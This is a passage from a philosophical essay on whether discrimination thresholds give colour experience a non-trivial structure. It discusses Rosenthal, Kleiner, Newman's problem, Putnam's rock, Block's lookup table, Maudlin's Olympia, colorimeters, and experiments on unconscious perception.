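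Philosophers who think that qualities have an intrinsic character will not accept that Bea has the red quality by definition. Chalmers says the inverted spectrum "plagues all structuralist accounts" of experience. A pure red and a pure blue can both have the coordinates (1, 0, 1), depending on whether the red or the blue axis is listed first. A structuralist can add constraints that distinguish the axes, but Chalmers expects the problem to recur. He argues that Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, could learn every structural fact about the experience of seeing a rose and still not know what it is like. Rosenthal thinks undetectable inversion seems conceivable only to someone who already assumes that qualities are conscious by nature and that people can know about them only from the first-person perspective.

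That dispute is about whether relations are all there is to a quality. The triviality objection is that the relations themselves are arbitrary, and Bea's case does not support it. Whichever state red light produces in her, her discriminations determine how far it is from the state that orange light produces. Exchanging the states moves the similarity relation with them and does not create a new one.

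### From stimuli to inner states

Rosenthal's step from coloured samples to the states in Ann's head pairs hues with states one-to-one, which is what Newman's construction requires.

Suppose, for example, that light of each hue warms Ann's retina by a slightly different amount. We can pair each amount of warmth with its hue and define the distance between two amounts as the number of JNDs between their hues. The amounts of warmth then have the structure of Ann's colour space, even though they have nothing to do with what she sees. If the light need not cause the states, we could use 80 of her eyelashes instead. In both cases the order of the stimuli is not arbitrary, but we choose arbitrarily what to pair with them.

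The condition of mediation excludes both. An experimenter could in principle test for it by changing the state while keeping the light the same. If she warmed Ann's retina to the temperature typical of green while showing her red, and Ann still sorted the sample with the reds, Ann would not be discriminating by warmth. Rosenthal's definitions already contain this condition, because he describes mental qualities as the properties of perceptual states "in virtue of which" someone makes discriminations. An argument that uses only the premise that discriminable stimuli elicit different qualities lacks the condition, so it cannot rule out the eyelashes.

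Even among the states that mediate discrimination, similarity can be measured in more than one way. Suppose that Ann's colour vision depends on eight patches of brain tissue arranged in a ring, and that hues activate them in the shuffled order, so that the patch for green lies between those for red and orange. Later processing responds to which patch is active, not to where it is, so Ann discriminates hues just as before. A neuroscientist who measured distances along the ring would recover the shuffled circle. On Rosenthal's account, this would be the wrong relation, because similarity between qualities derives from JNDs between stimuli. The position of a patch would matter only if it affected what Ann can tell apart.

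This makes Rosenthal's claim more modest than Lyre's claim that the structure of neural maps mirrors the structure of experience. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, criticises the assumption that a structure-preserving mapping links the two, and Rosenthal does not need that assumption. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, similarly argue that structural correspondence is not enough and that how the brain uses the states also matters.

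The pairing of stimuli with qualities also varies. People who look at a picture of a grey banana may experience a slightly yellow quality because they know what colour bananas are, and a grey patch can look tinted because of its surroundings. Rosenthal says that experimenters can avoid such effects when they test for JNDs. This is reasonable, since testing can also detect the effects. Someone who sees a faint yellow in the banana should match it to a faintly yellow patch.

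### What "physically closer" borrows from physics

Rosenthal's definition of a JND presupposes an ordering of stimuli by physical closeness, which a perceiver's responses do not provide.

Let the "swapped wavelength" of a light be its ordinary wavelength, except that lights between 530 and 540 nanometres, which are green, exchange numbers with lights between 630 and 640 nanometres, which are red. A green light of 535 nanometres, for example, has a swapped wavelength of 635. Every light of a single wavelength has exactly one swapped wavelength, and we can calculate either number from the other.

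An orange-red light of 629 nanometres and a green light of 530 have swapped wavelengths of 629 and 630, so by this measure they are very close. Ann can easily tell them apart, and she still could if we replaced the first with a light of 629.9, or 629.999. No light on one side of this boundary is one JND from a light on the other, because she can tell them apart however small the distance between them. The same is true at the other three edges of the exchanged bands, so the spectrum divides into five stretches, and no chain of JNDs among lights of a single wavelength leads from one to another. Rosenthal uses the lack of such a chain to explain why sight and hearing are different senses, so on this description Ann would have five senses for the spectrum alone.

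Nothing about Ann has changed. Rosenthal can reply that swapped wavelength is not a genuine physical magnitude. A prism spreads light out in order of wavelength, and no law of physics uses swapped wavelength. This is a good reply, but it relies on physics to exclude an arbitrary relation among stimuli before discrimination can exclude arbitrary relations among inner states. The reply is also harder to apply to ordinary coloured surfaces, which reflect light of many wavelengths at once. There are many ways to measure how close two such mixtures are, and mixtures that are far apart by most of these measures can look the same.

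We can avoid borrowing the order by using matches. Ann cannot tell a light of 529.9 nanometres from one of 530.1, although their swapped wavelengths differ by about 100. Renumbering the lights does not change which ones match. We can therefore define the distance between two stimuli as the number of links in the shortest chain between them in which each stimulus matches the next. With finely enough spaced samples, the shortest chain from red to orange on the even circle has 11 links, one more than the number of JNDs, because each link must fall just short of a JND. The shortest chain from red to green has 41. An experimenter who knew nothing about wavelengths, and could only recognise each sample when it came up again, would recover the original circle and not the shuffled one.

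Goodman hoped to do something similar by deriving an order from matching. Rosenthal does not take this route, which would make his definition of each quality less local than he wants. Without physics to identify a sample's nearest neighbours, the experimenter would have to compare that sample with every other one to be sure that no shorter chain existed.

### Kleiner's repair

Kleiner's solution to Newman's problem concerns experience itself and does not mention discrimination. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, showed that a structure easily qualifies as a structure of conscious experience if the only requirements are that its points are qualities and its axioms hold. For instance, one can give each quality a weight and multiply the existing distance between any two qualities by the sum of their weights. On the even circle, if green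 has the weight 3 and every other hue has the weight 1, lime becomes exactly as far from green as from orange. The new distances are as well defined as the old ones and meet the requirements equally well. Counting JNDs would rule out the new distances, since lime is 10 JNDs from green and 20 from orange.

Besides qualities such as the red in seeing red, experiences have higher-order properties that involve several qualities at once, such as the similarity that two shades appear to have. Kleiner's repair requires every relation in a proposed structure to come with a higher-order property that varies exactly as the relation does. When one experience changes into another, the property has to persist if the relation persists and disappear if the relation disappears. He reaches this requirement through two weaker ones. The first asks only that each relation come with some higher-order property,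 which might have nothing to do with the relation. The second adds that the property must involve the same number of qualities as the relation, which is not enough because a great many relations hold between pairs.

On the even circle, let the relation be "at most 10 JNDs apart", and suppose Ann sees red next to purple. The two hues look close. If purple changes to orange, the relation still holds and the hues still look close. If orange then changes to green, the relation fails and the hues no longer look close. In the shuffled order, red is a neighbour of purple and green but not of orange, so a property of Ann's experience that matched the shuffled relation would have to vanish when purple changed to orange and return when orange changed to green. Her experience seems to contain no such property.

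Kleiner's test and the discrimination test therefore give the same answer, but from different evidence. Kleiner's test uses how pairs of colours appear to someone, which Rosenthal regards as a poor foundation, whereas the discrimination test uses only her responses.

Kleiner's test also depends on restricting what counts as a property. If any condition that some experiences satisfy counts as a property of experience, then "containing red next to green, or green next to orange, or orange next to turquoise", and so on through the shuffled order, is a property that varies exactly as the shuffled relation does. Kleiner has to say that this is not a real higher-order property. He suggests that his proposal may belong with those that distinguish real relations from merely defined ones, and he seems to need this distinction from the start.

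### Structures with no symmetries

Kleiner admits a limit to his method. He describes a change that preserves a structure as an automorphism, a rearrangement of its members that leaves all their relations as they were. The even circle and the shuffled circle each have 16 automorphisms, and the two sets differ, so they distinguish the circles. But a structure in which every member has a unique position has only one automorphism, which moves nothing. Many different relations on the same members share that automorphism, and adding further relations may leave it unchanged.

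The lopsided circle, with red moved towards purple, is a structure of this kind, and so is its shuffled version. Automorphisms alone cannot distinguish the two. This looks awkward for anyone combining Kleiner's repair with Rosenthal's argument about inversion, because Rosenthal needs colour space to be lopsided.

Kleiner suggests that better mathematics might remove the limit. He also argues that a relation with no symmetries could not be part of the structure of experience. If such a relation had a matching higher-order property, that property would have to be present in every experience where the relation held. If there were two such experiences, a change from one to the other would preserve the property. But he assumes that no change preserves the relation, so the property would not vary as the relation does. He concludes that a structure is meaningful only to the extent that variations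 can probe it.

If this applied to colour, the repair would exclude the distances it was meant to protect. Kleiner notes, however, that the limit affects only a single relation that removes every symmetry by itself. The distances on the lopsided circle can be divided into several relations. Only red and purple are 7 JNDs apart, and only red and orange are 13 apart. Six pairs are 10 apart, and they form a symmetric chain from orange round to purple. Each of these relations leaves some symmetries, but together they remove them all. But this solution requires experience to contain a separate property for each distance, and it is doubtful that anyone can see that two hues are 13 JNDs apart rather than 14.

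A second way to avoid the limit is to use Kleiner's formal definitions, which are more permissive than his informal explanation. Formally, a change preserves a relation if the relation holds between certain qualities beforehand and between the qualities that replace them, whatever happens in the rest of the space. A change from red beside purple to orange beside yellow preserves the relation "at most 13 JNDs apart", even though no rearrangement of the whole lopsided circle preserves its distances. In the formal version of the argument, Kleiner assumes that no change preserves the relation for any of the qualities it relates. That assumption is false if the relation holds in two experiences and one can change into the other, because that change preserves it. So the limit does not seem to apply to colour space, however lopsided it is.

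### Other answers, and systems that cannot point

Lyre's answer concerns what he calls the Newman problem of the brain. Sense organs respond to changes and convert light, sound and chemicals alike into nerve impulses, so a brain can seemingly register only how its causes are related, not what they are. He gives the example of a set of objects with an order written ">". Readers may take the symbol to mean "greater than", but it could equally mean "older than" or "more jealous than". He proposes that some spatial and temporal relations in the world carry over directly into relations among neural states, so that at least these relations are not open to reinterpretation. As Kleiner observes, this answer is about what a subject can know of the world, not about what makes a theorist's structural claim substantial. It also does not immediately help with the colour circle, since the similarity of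 red to orange is not a relation in space or time.

Chalmers, following the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis, suggests that only natural relations should count. The shuffled distance is then irrelevant because it is unnatural, like swapped wavelength. Kleiner objects that what counts as natural may change as science develops, and that distinguishing natural relations from the rest may require the non-structural vocabulary that structuralists hoped to avoid. Discrimination could help to make that distinction. The JND distance is arguably natural because, unlike the shuffled distance, it helps to explain what Ann does.

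Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from Newman's problem, that experiences must have intrinsic qualities. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) proposes a version of this view based on integrated information theory, in which even the redness of red has an internal structure that introspection cannot penetrate. The relations between qualities would then depend on what each quality is in itself. But integrated information theory is also Kleiner's main example of a structural claim that Newman's theorem makes trivial, so it cannot ground those relations until someone shows how its own structures avoid triviality.

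Kleiner worries that, with animals and machines, nobody can use pointing to settle which similarity is meant. The worry extends to Rosenthal's quality-space theory, which Kleiner names, along with integrated information theory, as one of the few theories of consciousness exposed to Newman's problem in this way.

In Rosenthal's case this seems too pessimistic. An experimenter can train a pigeon to peck one key when two coloured lights match and another when they differ, then look for chains of matches from red to orange and from red to green. The lights she presents and the pecks she counts specify the relation, so the pigeon does not need to understand a word such as "similar", and the shuffled circle fails for the pigeon just as it does for Ann. Kleiner's own repair is harder to apply here, because she would have to know whether red and orange look close to the pigeon, and the pecks show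 only whether it can tell them apart.

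## A stored table of answers and a checksum: why untested stimuli matter

Suppose an experimenter tests Ann on every pair from a set of 100 colour samples, 4,950 pairs in all, and stores each of her answers, "same" or "different", in a small machine. The experimenter also prints a barcode on the back of every sample. When someone puts two samples in front of the machine, it reads the barcodes, looks up the pair and displays the stored answer. Its answers always match Ann's, so testing only these samples cannot distinguish the machine from Ann. The machine, the checksum program described later and the calculations about both are this reference's own illustrations.

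The stored answers have structure. If the samples form a row from red to yellow, each half a JND from the next, Ann answers "same" for the 99 pairs of neighbours and "different" for the other 4,851. A reader could work out the order of the row from the table, though not which end comes first. But the table is also just a list of pairs, like the relation N between the spoon, the brick, the ticket and the Moon, except that a machine reads it out. If the experimenter had typed in the answers for a shuffled row, the machine would have displayed those instead. The table could hold any of 2 to the power of 4,950 patterns of answers.

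Suppose someone adds sample 101, an orange-red halfway between samples 12 and 13. This creates 100 new pairs, none of which are in the table. Ann can judge each of them immediately. The experimenter could set the machine to display "different" for any unlisted pair, but it would then display "different" when sample 101 is paired with sample 12 or 13, which Ann cannot distinguish from it.

The requirement of counterfactual support excludes this machine. Samples 12 and 14 are one JND apart for Ann only if she would fail to distinguish sample 12 from a shade just short of sample 14, and that shade is not in the set. The machine has no stored answer for pairs that include such shades, so no two samples are one JND apart for it, and there are no JNDs to count.

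### A rock that runs every program

The same problem came up earlier in the philosophy of computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that a rock carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. He was attacking the view that having a mind consists in running the right program. If he was right, that view implies that the rock has a mind too.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example automaton alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and gravity from outside keep altering the rock, so it is never in the same total physical state twice. Each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 therefore has its own set of physical states. We can define state *a* as any physical state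 from the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and state *b* as any from the second, fourth or sixth. The rock then goes through *a, b, a, b, a, b, a*, which matches the automaton's alternation between A and B.

Chalmers objects that a system implements an automaton only if it would go from *a* to *b* however it came to be in *a*. He does not object that *a* and *b* are unnatural. In 1996 he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could exclude Putnam's, although he later appealed to natural relations in his answer to Newman's problem. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have gone into some third state, and nothing in Putnam's construction rules this out. An automaton may also have states C and D that never come up on a given run, and a real implementation needs physical counterparts for these that would follow the rule if the system were ever in them.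 Putnam matched the rock to a single run of the automaton, just as the table of 4,950 answers matches Ann's performance in a single experiment.

### A table that covers everything

The requirement of counterfactual support rules out the table only if some samples are missing from it. A table covering a million of the colours that people can distinguish would need about 500 billion pairs. Ann would need nearly 16,000 years to judge them at one pair a second, but an experimenter could calculate her answers from a model of her thresholds. At one bit per answer, they would take up 62.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

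New samples come without barcodes, so the machine would now need a sensor to measure each one and find the nearest sample on its list. With only a million samples listed, this rounding would cause mistakes close to Ann's thresholds. Ten times as many steps in each of the three dimensions of colour would make these mistakes much rarer. The list would then have a billion samples and half a billion billion pairs, which is still a finite number.

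Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, uses this kind of finiteness to argue against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone types. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every one in which the second speaker's contributions make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. After the person replies, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

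Such a machine would respond sensibly even to inputs nobody types, so it has full counterfactual support within the hour. Block still thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it.

Block roughly estimates that the machine would need 10 to the power of 1,500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. The million-sample colour table is small enough to build, so it does not need this defence. Judging a pair of colours takes one step, whereas the number of possible conversations multiplies with every sentence.

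Block extends the argument from typed sentences to the senses. He thinks that rounding off what reaches the sense organs, in fine enough steps, would make no difference to the brain or to behaviour. Even if this is wrong about people, he says, Martians whose eyes sent grids of black and white dots to their brains could still be intelligent, and they could receive only finitely many different pictures in a given time.

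*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. A similar argument might work against the colour table, because Ann's thresholds shift after she stares at a red wall for a while, but the table's answers stay the same. The experimenter could, however, add a table for each state Ann's eyes might be in and a schedule for switching between them. The machine would need more storage, possibly more than anyone could build, but it would still work in the same way.

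The full table does little to weaken Rosenthal's answer to the triviality objection. The settings of the bicycle lock had every structure of the right size at once, whereas the full table has one pattern of matches. An experimenter could have stored the shuffled circle in it, but the machine would then treat red as closer to green than to orange, and it would no longer have the ordinary colour circle. The similarity relation is therefore a definite fact about the machine, even though somebody chose it.

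The table is a bigger problem for the claim that discrimination is enough for having qualities. If Rosenthal's step from discriminable stimuli to different qualities applies to anything that discriminates, a memory card with a sensor has about as many colour qualities as Ann. He does not discuss lookup tables, and he could say he meant the step to cover only perceivers. He would then need an account of perceiving that excludes the machine, and an account that mentions only what a system can tell apart would not exclude it.

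Chalmers faces a similar difficulty with computation. He points out that a system can fairly easily meet his conditions for implementing an automaton with inputs and outputs, if it gives the right outputs, keeps a record of all its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. For example, suppose a device outputs zero whatever one types in. If it also has a record of its inputs and a dial, it counts as implementing an automaton that works out whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way. By the same reasoning, Block's lookup table may implement any automaton whose behaviour it matches.

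Chalmers's solution is to require states with many separate parts, each of which changes in a way that depends on the others. A fake can still meet this requirement, but only if every part keeps a record of all the parts. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. Chalmers admits that systems this large remain logically possible. One remedy he suggests is to require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, rather than a collection of special cases, though he leaves the details open.

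A condition like this would distinguish Ann from the table. She sees every colour using the same three kinds of light-sensitive cell, so damage to one kind would change many of her discriminations at once. Changing one entry in the table changes exactly one answer. I think this is the most promising way to exclude the full table, but it is a condition on how a system discriminates, which can't be derived from a count of JNDs.

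### How can unused answers matter now?

Some philosophers think that Chalmers's conditions are too strong, and that what a system *would* do cannot affect what it experiences now. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) argues for this with a pair of imaginary machines.

Klara runs a program that, according to some computational theory of consciousness, is enough to produce a toothache. She stores her data in a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for one symbol and an empty one for the other. Maudlin takes one particular run of the program and rearranges the troughs so that Klara visits them from left to right, using pipes to join two troughs wherever she would have returned to one. A simple mechanical arm can now replace her for this run. It travels along the row, filling and draining the same troughs that Klara would have. But the arm does this whatever the troughs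 contain, so it is not computing anything of interest.

Maudlin then adds the missing "would have" facts. Beside each trough he puts a copy of Klara, jammed at the corresponding step by a wooden block, and he chains the block to a float in the trough. If the water level had been different, the float would have moved, pulled out the block and started that copy, which would have taken over from the arm. He calls the whole machine Olympia. It does what the program requires for any contents of the troughs, so it counts as running the program. On the original run, though, no float moves, so the copies of Klara stay idle and only the arm operates.

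Next Maudlin hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, where it touches nothing. If a float now pulled out a block, the copy would jam. Olympia therefore no longer has the right counterfactuals, and the theory implies that her toothache is gone, although nothing that happens during the run has changed. Maudlin finds this incredible, because he holds that what someone experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity during that period.

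Maudlin uses a pinball machine to argue that systems can differ in their counterfactuals without differing in their physical activity. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though removing them changes where a different push would have sent it.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, puts the point to Chalmers using a robot that looks at a red square. Suppose the robot's program gives it a bright experience of red. While the square stays in view, the robot takes one particular route through the program. Bishop deletes the routes not taken, one at a time, until the robot merely goes through a fixed sequence. It reports a red square throughout. If the first robot has the experience and the last one does not, some deletion of unused code must have changed or ended it. Bishop thinks this is absurd and concludes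 that the two have the same experience. Since any physical system can match a fixed sequence in Putnam's way, anyone who says that the program gives the robot experiences has to say that a rock has them too.

Chalmers objected that the clockwork robot is not sensitive to its input. Bishop replies that damage to the first robot's camera could leave the image of a red square stuck in its memory. That robot would be insensitive to its surroundings too, yet its program would be reading the same data as before, so its experience should not change. This does not quite meet the objection, because the damaged robot, unlike the clockwork robot, would still respond differently if something altered the image in its memory. Chalmers had already given this kind of answer for a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, whose inputs he locates further in, for instance at the visual cortex.

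Maudlin's critics have attacked different steps of his argument. According to *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), Olympia is not computing, because the input to a computation has to be an active cause of it, and the water in the troughs does not cause the arm's movements. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the actual computations.

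Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, keeps the idea that consciousness depends on activity but changes the account of computation. On his account, computational activity depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. The idle copies of Klara are then unnecessary, and a system can run a program for some inputs without being able to run it for all of them. This narrows the requirement of counterfactual support. Ann can discriminate reds while something has disabled her discrimination of blues. The table of 100 samples still fails the requirement, because it lacks answers for pairs right next to the ones it has.

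### Which quality, and whether it is conscious

Maudlin and Bishop ask whether there is any experience at all. Rosenthal instead uses counterfactuals to settle which mental quality a perceptual state has, and he uses his higher-order thought theory to settle whether the state is conscious. A higher-order thought either occurs at the time or does not, so he can agree with Maudlin that an idle piece of metal does not start or stop a toothache.

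A stimulus that is never presented could still change which quality someone has. Suppose Ann is looking steadily at sample 12, and someone has put a device in her visual system that is idle now but would jam the system if sample 14 appeared. She can no longer tell the two samples apart. If qualities depend on what she would discriminate, the quality she has now seems less precise, even though everything going on in her is the same as before.

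This is odd, but easier to accept than a toothache that vanishes. Many classifications, such as whether a glass is fragile, depend on what would happen in other circumstances. Maudlin himself grants that intelligence and understanding look more like dispositions than toothaches do. He adds that the problem returns for particular acts, since Olympia would solve a problem intelligently with the extra metal out of the way and stupidly with it in place, even though the machine does the same thing both times. A defender of Rosenthal could say that this is less troubling for unconscious qualities, because nobody has a strong intuition about what those are like.

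The harder question is whether the device would change how sample 12 *looks* to Ann. Rosenthal also uses discriminations to explain appearances, so he cannot just leave that question to the theory of consciousness. But he describes an appearance of red as things seeming the way they characteristically do when someone sees a red object, and a device installed this morning need not change what is characteristic. Because he separates qualities from awareness, he can say that if Ann's higher-order thought stays the same, the sample looks the same to her even though her quality has changed. Someone who thinks that qualities are conscious by nature, as Block does, cannot say this, so if they also defined qualities by discrimination, Maudlin's argument would apply to them in full.

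One could also argue that the device does not take away Ann's ability. A glass wrapped in thick foam will not break if dropped, but most people would say that it is still fragile and that the foam protects it. Likewise, the device interferes with an ability that Ann still has. The cells that respond to sample 12 would respond slightly differently to sample 14, so the basis of her ability is at work even while she looks at only one sample.

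The full colour table is like Olympia, whose counterfactuals depend on separate machinery that plays no part in what she is doing. When the machine reads one entry, the other 499,999,499,999 are idle, and we could delete them all without affecting the answer it is about to give. Maudlin arrives at a similar distinction. He allows that a mind may need the right counterfactuals, but says that the system's activity must support them directly.

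### A program that notices every change

Unlike the table, which only stores answers, a checksum program computes a short code from a file. Someone who receives a copy can repeat the calculation to check whether the file has changed. One common version, SHA-256, produces a code of 256 bits (ones and zeros). Two different files can in principle share a code, but this is rare enough to ignore here.

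Suppose that each file stores one colour in 24 bits, eight each for the amounts of red, green and blue. There are then 16,777,216 possible files. The program can tell any two apart by comparing their codes, including files that nobody has ever made, and it uses the same procedure for every pair. It therefore has counterfactual support and a uniform mechanism, so requiring these does not exclude it.

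But the codes have no graded order. Changing one bit of the file changes about half of the code's 256 bits, and so does replacing the file with an unrelated one, so the codes for two nearly identical greys are about as different as the codes for black and white.

Counting JNDs does not help. The program detects a change of one bit, which is the smallest possible change to a file, so two files that differ in one bit are one JND apart. The number of JNDs between any two files is then the number of bits in which they differ, which has little to do with how similar the colours are. For example, the neighbouring greys 127 and 128 are 01111111 and 10000000 in binary, so they differ in every bit.

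| Pair of files (red, green, blue) | Differing bits | Total difference in the three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| black (0, 0, 0) and white (255, 255, 255) | 24 | 765 |
| grey (127, 127, 127) and grey (128, 128, 128) | 24 | 3 |
| black (0, 0, 0) and dark red (128, 0, 0) | 1 | 128 |

By this count, the two greys are as far apart as black and white, and black is right next to dark red. An experimenter could object that differing bits are the wrong measure of physical closeness for colours and use the total difference in the three numbers instead. The smallest step is then a change of one in one number, which the program also detects, so the count of JNDs is 765 between black and white, 3 between the two greys and 128 between black and dark red. This looks much more like a colour space, but the program has contributed nothing to it, because the count reproduces whichever measure the experimenter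 chooses.

With Ann the count does add something, because we can learn her uneven thresholds only by testing her, not from any physical measure of the samples. Her matches also put the samples in order without using a physical measure. The checksum program never matches two different files, so we could shuffle all 16.7 million files in any way and every verdict would still be correct. For the same reason, the eight hues could be arranged in any of 2,520 circles.

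The programmer could make the program less sharp by having it round each number down to a multiple of 8 before it calculates the code. Any red value from 0 to 7 would then give the same result, as would any from 8 to 15, and so on up to 255, which makes 32 groups. The program now has limits, and an experimenter who already knows the order of the numbers can count 31 JNDs from 0 to 248. But every value matches everything in its own group and nothing outside it, so no chain of matches leads from one group to the next, as it can with Ann's matches, which overlap. The program's verdicts alone still do not show whether the group from 0 to 7 is closer to the group from 8 to 15 or to the group from 248 to 255.

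## A colour-measuring instrument and a person who discriminates without awareness

Print works and paint shops check colours with a colorimeter. A typical one shines a lamp on a sample and passes the reflected light through three filters, which together imitate the sensitivity of an average human eye. A sensor behind each filter turns the light into a voltage, and a circuit converts the three voltages into numbers on a display. Metamers that look alike under that lamp therefore give about the same reading.

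A colorimeter can measure a sample that nobody anticipated, unlike the table of stored answers, and its matches overlap, unlike those of the checksum program. In an invented example, the readings for any sample along one line of colours scatter around its true value with a standard deviation of one unit, and a circuit displays "different" when the readings for two samples are more than three units apart. For samples three units apart, the circuit displays "different" on half of the trials, so they are one JND apart by the 50 per cent criterion. It does so on about 24 per cent of trials for samples two units apart, and on about 76 per cent for samples four units apart. So a sample at 10 matches one at 12, and the one at 12 matches one at 14, but the samples at 10 and 14 do not match. With enough samples, an experimenter could work out their order from the circuit's displays alone, as she could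 from Ann's responses.

A colorimeter meets the conditions that excluded simpler devices. The voltages cause the readings, which a technician can confirm by covering one sensor with tinted glass and watching the readings change. The same three sensors measure every sample, so the instrument also has the uniform mechanism that the full colour table lacked. By the argument that would give the table colour qualities, a colorimeter has a large space of them, with its own discrimination thresholds.

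Most people would say that a colorimeter has no mental qualities, because nothing looks any way to it. Rosenthal cannot give that reason, because he holds that mental qualities also occur when nothing looks any way to anyone. His evidence is that people discriminate stimuli that they do not consciously distinguish.

### Differences that people do not report

In Diana Raffman's matching experiment, people looked at pairs of adjacent colour patches. Some pairs were identical. In the others, the second patch had a slightly longer wavelength (a shorthand, since the colours were mixtures of lights), but the difference was always below the threshold for conscious detection, which Raffman had set in a pilot at 75 per cent correct. When people judged the patches the same, a disc appeared in the hue of one of them, chosen at random, and they adjusted it to match both. Rosenthal reports that their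 settings varied more or less systematically with the patches' wavelengths, although they had called each pair "same". Since they saw all the patches consciously, he concludes that conscious qualities have aspects people are not conscious of, and that these aspects guided the matching.

The colorimeter would produce the same pattern. It displays "same" when two readings fall within its tolerance, as they do for the samples at 10 and 12 and for those at 12 and 14. If a motor set a coloured disc to the average of each pair of readings, the disc would settle near 11 for the first pair and near 13 for the second, because the motor uses the readings directly. So Raffman's result shows that people's verdicts are coarser than the states behind them, and Rosenthal needs the further point that people take themselves to be matching by how the patches look. Someone could accept that point and still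 say that the patches did look very slightly different, by too little for anyone to call them different.

Beauny, de Heering and colleagues (2020), in *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images*, tested people with black-and-white photographs instead of colours. Half showed open country and half showed highways, and each appeared for at most 15 milliseconds. The researchers recruited 45 psychology students and excluded seven who did the task badly. On each trial, the students decided whether the scene was natural or urban, then rated what they had seen. They were right 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, when they said that no picture had appeared, 63 per cent when they had seen something but felt they were guessing what it was, and 93 per cent when they had at least a little confidence.

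The researchers also tested whether consciously recognised scenes could account for the students' overall accuracy. Suppose that at some exposure time a student says she can identify 20 per cent of the scenes, and she answers correctly on 65 per cent of all the scenes. If she were at chance (50 per cent) on the scenes she could not identify, these would contribute 40 percentage points. To supply the other 25 points, she would have to be right on 125 per cent of the scenes she could identify, which is impossible. For the typical student, even perfect accuracy on the recognised scenes could not explain the total over about 60 per cent of the range between the exposure time at which accuracy rose above chance and the one at which she identified nearly everything. Some students were cautious about claiming to recognise a scene, but some accuracy remained unexplained after a correction for this.

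But the surplus disappeared when Beauny and colleagues repeated the calculation with all the scenes students said they had *detected*. Students who discriminated successfully were apparently aware of seeing something. The experiment is good evidence that people can categorise a scene without being aware of its category, but it gives no evidence that they can do so without being aware of the picture.

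Very faint stimuli raise the same difficulty. In *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, people judged the direction of a tiny misalignment between two lines. At an exposure of 980 microseconds, they were right 55 per cent of the time, although they could not use visibility to tell which of two displays contained the misalignment. But at 1,150 microseconds, they judged the direction correctly on 62 per cent of the trials where they had picked the right display and on 53 per cent of the rest, so their discrimination was related to what they saw.

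### A colour that nobody saw

In *Colour constancy for an unseen surface*, Norman, Akins and colleagues showed participants a small coloured disc for 12.5 or 37.5 milliseconds. A ring appeared around the same spot 50 milliseconds after the disc first appeared, which stops people from seeing the disc. Participants had to say as quickly as possible whether the ring was blue or green. People answer faster when the disc matches the ring in colour, even if they never see the disc.

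The researchers then separated matching by the light that reaches the eye from matching by surface colour. They simulated a scene under two lights, one like direct sunlight and the other like average daylight, and moved the boundary between them so that the disc appeared under the first light and the ring under the second. The disc sent the same light to the eye as the green ring did. But a surface that sends that light in direct sunlight is blue, so the disc matched the blue ring in surface colour.

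The unseen disc made people faster with the blue ring and slower with the green one. The advantage for surface colour was about 26 milliseconds after the shorter disc and 31 after the longer one. It also appeared in a second experiment, where people could not predict whether the lighting would change, and in a third, where dark borders on the ring removed a contrast that the ring had shared with the disc. The advantage ranged from 14 to 70 milliseconds across the three experiments, each of which had only ten participants. When participants afterwards had to say whether a disc had been present, each group did no better than chance, although in two of the experiments two people could detect the longer disc.

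Rosenthal considers this result decisive. He argues that a conscious state and an unconscious one matched in colour, so both must have had qualitative character. (He writes that the stimuli did not match in "spectral reflectance", but the simulated surfaces had the same reflectance and differed in the light they reflected.) Norman and colleagues conclude that people can perceive surface colour without any prior conscious sensation of colour. It does follow from the result that the unseen disc and the blue ring put people into states with something in common. But a difference in response times cannot settle whether the common property was a mental quality, which is the question in dispute.

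The evidence on unseen colours is also mixed. Norman and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which people confused a white disc with blue more easily than with green. When the disc was hidden, however, it acted like a green one, which it resembled in the screen's physical output. They suggest that contrast with the background may have caused this, since the white disc matched neither ring. If they are wrong, hidden colours sometimes affect people according to the physical light, which makes people more like the colorimeter in that respect.

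Norman and colleagues calibrated their screen with a colorimeter. It would have given almost identical readings for the disc and the green ring, whereas the participants' visual systems allowed for the lighting. Engineers can narrow this difference. A digital camera that corrects its white balance also allows for the lighting, though crudely, and few people would say this gives it mental qualities.

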